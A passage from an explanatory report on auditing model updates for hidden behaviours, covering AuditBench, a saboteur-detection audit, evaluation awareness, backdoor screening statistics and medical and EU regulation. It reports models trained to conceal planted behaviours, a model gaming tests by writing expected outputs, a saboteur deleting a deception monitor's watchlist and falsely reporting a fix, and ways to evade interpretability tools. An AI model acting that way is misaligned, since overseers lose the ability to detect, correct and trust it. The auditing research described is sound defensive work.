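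The tools in the upper part of the table do not require access to the weights. Tools that use a model's internals did less well, and whether they helped depended on how the model had been trained. For models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. With the stronger concealment training, the internal tools did an average of 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone.

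The best tool, text completion in batches, worked much better on some groups of models than on others. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of attempts on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0 per cent, so it must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the other two groups. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

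Continuing raw text probably works well on the document models because it resembles their training. An ordinary supplier is more likely to train on examples of good answers than on articles about the model's own faults, so the lower figures may be a better guide to real updates.

In individual cases, a suitable tool helped the agent find the hidden change. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoder features, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with prefilling in batches. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, user sampling revealed the condition. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried claiming to work there too.

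### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave a language model each tool's output and the correct answer, and asked whether the output pointed to that answer. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because agents did not make full use of their tools. Agents with simple text completion did not try it in two thirds of their attempts. They succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time on document models whose behaviour the batch version reliably revealed. Agents with prefilling often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

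Other tools distracted the agents. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating these. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone. They were better at noticing when a model gives in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone), but worse at noticing a concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with 60).

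An agent may also have the right evidence but fail to draw the right conclusion. One model wrote programs that passed a known set of tests without solving the problem. Its autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is closely related to this behavior. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the model was writing the expected test results into its programs, though the connection is much easier to see after reading the answer.

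Earlier scores for relevant tokens or readable features therefore measure only the first half of an audit. In AuditBench, the most effective improvement was having software run a tool many times with varied inputs, so that success did not depend on whether the agent kept trying. Sheshadri and colleagues think this automation may matter less as agents become more capable.

### Later results on the same models

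Shenoy and colleagues found that introspection adapters scored 59 per cent, against 53 for the next-best tool. That is only slightly above the 58.0 per cent that the corrected edition of AuditBench gives the best older tool. Both tests used the same agent and allowed ten guesses and 16 attempts, but someone would have to run both tools on the corrected models to settle which is better.

Sheshadri and colleagues accidentally trained some of their models to finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. This happened because, in the data for the stronger concealment training, an average of 11.2 per cent of the training pairs contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The researchers discovered the problem when they had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour nobody had planted. About a fifth of the transcripts contained invented replies. After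 the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate of invented replies in the worst model fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent on a set of test prompts.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) use a different AuditBench score in *WaXup*, the share of a model's individual descriptions of itself that are correct. They trained an introspection adapter on averages of labelled updates as well as on the updates themselves, which kept it from memorising the 520 training models. On Qwen models with 14 billion weights, this raised the share by 4.7 percentage points, or 31 per cent, which implies an increase from about 15 to about 20 per cent.

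That figure is not directly comparable with the 59 per cent, because the agent needs only one correct guess in ten, whereas this score counts every description. The LoRAcle scores followed yet another rule, so the published figures cannot be used to rank all these methods together.

Which models are hardest depends on the method. Boëlle and colleagues gained least, 0.36 points, on models trained on documents with KTO, but text completion in batches handled the Llama version of these models easily.

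### What the scores leave out

All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent must make ten guesses about each. It would have to do the same for a harmless model, so the success rate does not measure false alarms. Suppose a website screens 10,000 adapters, of which ten are harmful. A tool that catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would produce six correct warnings and about 500 false ones.

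Google DeepMind tested an agent for false alarms. The agent questions two models and reports systematic differences between them, and it seldom reported any when the models were identical. But this is the easiest case, because even a harmless update changes a model, and the reviewer has to decide which changes matter.

The planted behaviours are a further difficulty because narrow finetuning leaves unusually clear traces, as the comparisons of activations showed, and because some of the behaviours are weak. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the Qwen versions of AuditBench's models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. In the other six, there may be little for an auditor to find.

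Training can also change a model in ways that a benchmark's answer key leaves out. Google DeepMind's team gave their agent a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The agent missed this, but it reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less structured, that it had stopped formatting code, and that it no longer pointed out that it was an AI when someone asked for help in a dangerous situation. The team checked several of these differences, and they seemed to be real. This audit would count as a failure on a benchmark, even though a customer would want to know about all of these changes.

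Kane and colleagues offer some evidence on behaviour that nobody planted. Their method starts from a suspicion. The auditor finetunes the model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but lets only a fraction p of the adapter's weights change. A model that already has a tendency to behave this way should need fewer adjustable weights to learn it. The score is

R = (behaviour after training a fraction p of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them).

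Kane and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run code. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, and other researchers had found it only with a very large search. With 5 per cent of the adapter's weights adjustable, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found in this model. With too many adjustable weights, the difference disappeared because the model could learn any of the three behaviours. The auditor still has to think of the behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

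The models in these tests are also much smaller than the leading models, which have more than a trillion weights. AuditBench's main models have 70 billion, and those in its other set have 14 billion. The auditor was also a small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. It's hard to say whether larger models would be easier or harder to audit overall.

The models also had no training against most of the tools. Their concealment training taught them not to admit a behaviour when questioned, and even that made several tools useless. A determined attacker might also train a model to keep a behaviour out of its autoencoder features or to mislead an activation oracle. An attacker can also use cryptography to plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection can find.

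### What developers compare before a release

Companies face the same problem when they train a new version of their own model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write the standard safety tests, so the tests cover only risks someone has already thought of. Comparing a new model with an earlier one might reveal other risks.

Anthropic makes such comparisons in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic reported no new concerning properties for Opus 5, and found the behaviour of Mythos 5 roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In September 2026, it raised its risk rating from very low to low for Mythos 5.1.

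Besides questioning Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and maps of how features lead to an answer. But outsiders can't tell from a rating such as "low" which behaviours changed between two versions.

Google DeepMind's agent gives more specific answers. The team ran it 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models and picked out the most interesting differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline number when it refused a request about weapons or severe violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero of its short stories Elias Thorne. The team presents the agent as a proof of concept and suggests using it to compare candidates for release.

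In tests with planted differences, the agent was better at describing a behaviour than at finding the condition that triggers it. Introspection adapters had the same weakness when their output showed that a model had stopped refusing requests, but not that a cipher was needed to trigger this. The condition may matter more to a reviewer than the behaviour itself, because it determines who will encounter the behaviour.

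Anthropic has also tested whether its audit would catch a bad model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When an engineer asked one of the saboteurs to repair a program that monitors other models for deception, the model stopped the program from crashing by deleting the list of things to look for, and reported that the problem was fixed.

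An automated system held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then spent up to two hours reviewing the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly and was more than 97 per cent sure about each of the three saboteurs. The automated report alone identified only one of them. The summaries of individual conversations nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but the system lost this information when it combined them. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1.

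The harmless versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs' averages look normal. If the auditor had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5, their scores would have stood out, but so would those of the two harmless versions. The test was also easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. With only two harmless models, a perfect result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78 per cent.

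Comparisons between versions become harder to interpret if the newer model is better at recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools found signs in the model's internals that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected what it did in 43 per cent of audit conversations. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. If the new version also behaves better in the audit, the improvement may be real, or the model may just be noticing more of the tests. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

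## What a reviewer needs before accepting an update

A company that audits its own model can search the training data, retrain the model or postpone the release. A hospital that buys an update may have only the file and a short description. Before accepting the update, the hospital needs a report that others can check, as they could check the record TEIRESIAS kept for rule 383.

### Six things to report

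The table below covers the update that makes summaries of patients' notes shorter but also makes them omit allergies when a note mentions a certain clinic. The middle column is an invented report on the update, and the last column lists the methods that come closest to supplying each entry.

| The report should state | Example | Closest current method |
|---|---|---|
| What the update changes | Summaries are 40 per cent shorter, and many say "none" where they should list allergies | Diff Mining, weight summaries, LoRAcles, introspection adapters |
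| Under which conditions | The allergies disappear only if the note mentions the clinic | LoRAcles for some subjects and situations, a weight statistic for trigger words |
| On what evidence | A row of the weight summary, and 160 of 200 test summaries | Weight summaries, followed by a removal test |
| How this compares with the brief | The brief covers the shorter summaries but not the missing allergies | A language model that reads the weight summary and the brief together |
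| What nobody examined | Notes in other languages, and use alongside other adapters | None |
| How sure the reviewer is | 90 per cent, and nine in ten earlier findings with this score were right | None for updates in ordinary use |

No method can guarantee a complete list of changes, so a report could be accurate and still omit the allergies.

The conditions that trigger a changed behavior are harder to find than the change itself. Diff Interpretation Tuning and introspection adapters had trouble finding triggers, and Bulut told the language model reviewing weight summaries not to guess the trigger, which the summaries can't show.

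The weight summaries are strongest as evidence. Every row the reviewer cited in a finding was on the page, so another person could look it up.

The comparison with the brief also worked fairly well. Bulut had the reviewer judge each of 47 backdoored finetunes under three briefs, one of which allowed the hidden change. The reviewer got all three verdicts right for 39 of the finetunes. But Bulut wrote the briefs and assumed they were correct. A customer who asks only for "better summaries" gives the reviewer almost nothing to compare against, so a brief should also list what must stay the same.

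A language model may not notice that its evidence is incomplete. When the reviewer received no weight summary, it put the probability of a problem at exactly 50 per cent all 20 times, which is sensible. For adapters, half of the page was empty and the page stated this, yet the reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored ones. Very few updates in the study scored between 21 and 59, so it must have rated nearly all of these adapters as probably safe. Ordinary software could report what was examined more reliably, by listing the matrices it read and the texts it ran, but it would still miss any omission that its programmers had not thought of.

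### Removing the part said to cause the effect

An explanation that names part of an update makes a prediction, which is that the effect will go away without that part. If the report blames one component of the singular value decomposition, the reviewer can subtract it from the finetuned weights,

W′ = W − σₖuₖvₖᵀ,

and run the same inputs again. Suppose the report on the hospital's update blames component 3. The hospital takes 200 notes that list an allergy and mention the clinic, and summarises them with five versions of the model. The results might be:

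| Version | Summaries without the allergy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 of 200 | 180 words |
| Base model with the whole update | 160 of 200 | 105 words |
| Update without component 3 | 4 of 200 | 108 words |
| Update without component 5, which is about as strong | 157 of 200 | 121 words |
| Base model with component 3 alone | 150 of 200 | 176 words |

Removing component 3 restores nearly all the allergies to the summaries, while removing another component of similar strength does not, so the smaller update alone doesn't explain the improvement. The summaries also stay short without component 3, so it contributes little to what the hospital ordered. The last row shows that component 3 can cause the omissions on its own.

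Bulut's removal test took rows out of the weight summary and left the update unchanged. It showed which rows the reviewer relied on, but not whether the weights behind them caused the redirect. A reviewer could honestly rely on a misleading row, so removing rows and changing the update are both useful tests. Removing the news expert from FlexOlmo was closer to what the hospital needs, because the researchers changed the model and watched its behaviour.

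A removal test can mislead if the effect depends on a threshold or has more than one cause. Take again the unit that outputs ReLU(s − 1), and suppose two components of the update add to s:

| Amounts the two components add | Output with both | Output with only the first | Output with only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit activates when its total input exceeds 1, and two components of an update contribute 0.6 and 0.7. Removing either one stops the effect, so a reviewer who removed only one would attribute the whole effect to it. If each contributes 1.5, the unit stays active whichever one is removed, and a reviewer who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Removing components in groups would reveal this, but an update with 16 components has 65,535 possible groups, so the reviewer has to start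 with the ones the explanation names.

The reviewer must also be able to produce the effect. If nobody knows that the clinic's name matters, the test notes may not mention it, and the summaries will then list the allergies both before and after the removal. But a small change in probabilities may be enough to test. In Bulut's backdoored finetunes, the wrong host name became more likely even without the trigger, so a reviewer could check whether removing a component reverses that change.

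Once the hospital has found the harmful component, it may want to leave that component out and use the rest. That would be a new update, which needs its own tests.

### How many warnings would be right

Suppose a website screens 10,000 updates, 100 of which contain a backdoor, using a reviewer with the error rates Bulut measured on full finetunes. In those tests, the reviewer caught 85 per cent of the backdoored updates and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of the clean ones (7 of 320).

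| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 217 | 9,683 | 9,900 |
| All | 302 | 9,698 | 10,000 |

Only 85 of the 302 flags are right, or 28 per cent. The false alarms outnumber the backdoors found because there are 99 times as many clean updates as backdoored ones. In general,

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of updates with a backdoor, d is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of clean updates that it wrongly flags. If one update in ten had a backdoor, 81 per cent of the flags would be right. If one in a thousand did, the figure would be about 4 per cent. The same reviewer could therefore be very useful for files from a suspicious source and nearly useless for files from a reliable one.

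An update that passes the screening has about a 1 in 650 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 100 before screening. But 15 backdoored updates still pass, and users may trust them more because they passed.

A test on 320 clean updates gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Bulut calculated that the true rate could be as high as 4.07 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the website would have 403 false alarms, and only 17 per cent of its flags would be right. These figures also apply only to one kind of backdoor in one small model.

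The reviewer's scores don't reliably separate backdoored finetunes from false alarms. The backdoored finetunes it caught scored between 68 and 96, and its false alarms scored between 60 and 90, so a score of 85 could belong to either. In this collection, most flags would be wrong. To give a meaningful confidence figure, the website would have to record how often earlier flags with similar scores were right, among updates like the ones it screens.

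#### Adding a second check

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. This means the second check is no more likely to flag a clean update that the first wrongly flagged than any other clean update, and no more likely to miss a backdoor that the first missed than any other backdoor. The table assumes that both checks have the error rates above.

| Rule for keeping a flag | Backdoors found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
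|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 85 | 217 | 28% |
| Both checks flag the update, independent errors | 72 | 5 | 94% |
| Either check flags the update, independent errors | 98 | 428 | 19% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats two thirds of the first's false alarms | 72 | 145 | 33% |

Requiring two independent flags would nearly eliminate the false alarms, but the reviewer would miss 28 backdoors instead of 15. Most of the benefit would disappear if the checks made the same mistakes.

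The two thirds in the last row comes from a real comparison on 960 clean updates of three kinds. Bulut's reviewer raised false alarms on 12 of them, and the keyword script, run on the same pages, also flagged eight of those 12. The script flagged 61 of the 960 in all, so if its errors were independent of the reviewer's, the expected overlap would be less than one. Asking the same reviewer again is no better, since every verdict was the same when 31 pages went through a second time under new identifiers.

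Checks that use different evidence are more promising. Reviewing the weights and testing the running models together caught all 47 backdoored finetunes, though neither check did so alone. But both used the same language model and the same six example tasks, so a hidden rule that acts only in quite different tasks could escape both. Bulut does not report how often both checks flagged the same clean update. Even if the checks' ordinary mistakes were independent, an attacker could also run both before publishing an update and adjust it until it passed.

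### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulators already have to decide what to ask of a system that changes after they have approved it. In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the product. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency recommends that a plan contain:

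- a description of each planned change and the reason for it
- a protocol for collecting the data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the new version
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how one change affects another and what all of them do together.

The description sets out the planned changes, and the FDA wants it to cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The assessment of combined changes would be just as useful for merged updates, because their combined effect isn't always the sum of their separate effects.

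The manufacturer sets the pass marks before retraining and keeps the test data separate from the development data. The tests must also cover any part of the product's specification that the change might unintentionally affect. If a new version fails because of the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that change.

The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original product and the last modified version. Suppose a program detects 92 per cent of cases of a disease, and a new version may be at most 1 percentage point worse. Six updates that each lose 0.8 points would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but the program would then detect only 87.2 per cent of cases. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would already be 1.6 points.

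The FDA asks for documentation and tests, but doesn't require the manufacturer to explain what the new weights compute. The reason for a change might just be that more data on a group of patients has become available. This review would probably catch a summariser that often leaves out allergies, as long as the specification mentions allergies and the tests include notes from the clinic.

The current edition of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025, has the same title, and its summary describes the same three parts. FDA guidance is not legally binding. An international forum of device regulators has also finalised a document on how agencies may adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

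### Modified systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring and lending. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. As in the United States, the provider can avoid repeating the process by describing its changes in advance.

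datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a distributor, user organisation or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations. A hospital that added a downloaded adapter to such a system could therefore become responsible for documenting and testing the result.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards and guidelines. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) listed substantial modification among the subjects on which the EU's AI Office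 was still developing guidelines.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the 2026 amendments did not postpone these rules. They largely require documentation, and a firm that modifies someone else's model enough to become a provider has to document only its modification, including any new training data.

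Few firms that finetune models will reach that point. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a finetune would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A set of 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each contains only 3 million. Someone could train a backdoored adapter on those examples and stay far below the threshold, because it depends on how much computing power the training used, not on what the model learned.

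### A refused phone contract

The European Court of Justice has also ruled on what people can demand when software makes a decision about them. Its press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the dispute. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed that her credit standing was very good.

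In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to an explanation. It must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

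The Court added that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, although "actually applied" sounds like a demand for a faithful explanation. A company can work this out for a neural network without understanding how the network works. In the earlier loan example, an applicant with a large debt and a missed payment had a risk score of 60, and one with only the debt scored 30. If the bank refuses anyone above 50, it can tell the first applicant that the loan would have gone through without the missed payment. This is true whether the program adds up points or looks up the answer in a table.

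The ruling covers individual decisions, so it gives nobody a right to know what an update changed. But an update can make an explanation wrong. If the bank finetunes its model in March and refuses a loan in April, it has to test the changed data on the finetuned model. Running the application through the base model as well would show whether the update changed the outcome, but the Court did not ask for that comparison.

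| Rule | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Documentation, and tests with pass marks set in advance | In use, through non-binding guidance |
| AI Act, substantial modification of a high-risk system | A new assessment, based on documentation and tests | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, modified general-purpose model | Mainly documentation | Applies now, but few finetunes are large enough |
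| Court of Justice, C-203/22 | An explanation of one decision | Applies now |

### Whether thorough testing would be enough

Patients rely on doctors' qualifying exams, supervised practice and record of results, and don't expect them to explain how their neurons produced a diagnosis. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a similar approach that the FDA is considering for generative AI. A device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. Clinical trials could follow, including shadow deployment, where the software runs alongside normal care without influencing it. The FDA might also accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents these as ideas for discussion, not policy. The comment period ended in October 2026.

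Testing measures what users care about, and anyone can calculate its error margins. If a model's true failure rate is r, the chance that it passes all n randomly chosen tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent. A hospital that finds no missing allergy in 3,000 randomly chosen summaries can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in a thousand omit an allergy. No current explanation of a neural network comes with such a guarantee. Explanations can also be wrong, and in Bulut's study, running the models found more backdoors than reading the weights did.

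But the guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample. If the hospital tests notes from January and an attacker has chosen a phrase that will first appear in June, the 3,000 successes provide no information about that phrase. Similarly, Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit, because a deceptive model would behave well under observation. He compares testing such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable. He adds that people can discover a workaround for a model's safeguards only by trying it, whereas a good enough view of the model's internals might let developers block all such workarounds.

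Amodei runs Anthropic, which has an interest in the argument because it hopes to profit from selling models that can explain their decisions. But he is cautious in the essay about what the methods can do, and he opposes requiring inspections of a model's internals for now because it isn't clear what a law should require. The evidence on updates supports that caution, since the methods that read weights have mostly been tested against attackers who didn't try to hide from them.

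Testing also can't give the Austrian customer the explanation she needed. Even if a credit model were right 99 per cent of the time, she couldn't tell whether it was wrong about her, or which piece of data to dispute. The Court of Justice based the right to an explanation on people's right to contest a decision, and an average error rate does little to help them do that.

Testers need someone to decide what counts as a failure. Lenz criticises the FDA's paper for not discussing how manufacturers should set the requirements that determine pass marks, especially for software that can give many acceptable answers. Vague requirements make failures hard to identify whether the reviewer tests the model or reads its weights.

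If the hospital trusts the supplier and the update has a narrow purpose, thorough testing is probably a better use of its time than studying explanations, which are most useful for choosing the tests. If a weight summary suggests that something has changed around the word "allergies", 200 notes that list allergies will reveal more than 3,000 chosen at random. Neither tests nor today's explanations can rule out a hidden trigger, so with an unknown supplier the hospital should also limit the damage a trigger could do. A simple program could compare each patient summary with the allergy list in the patient's record and add any missing allergies. A company could allow generated code to contact only approved hosts, which would block Bulut's redirect even if nobody had found it.
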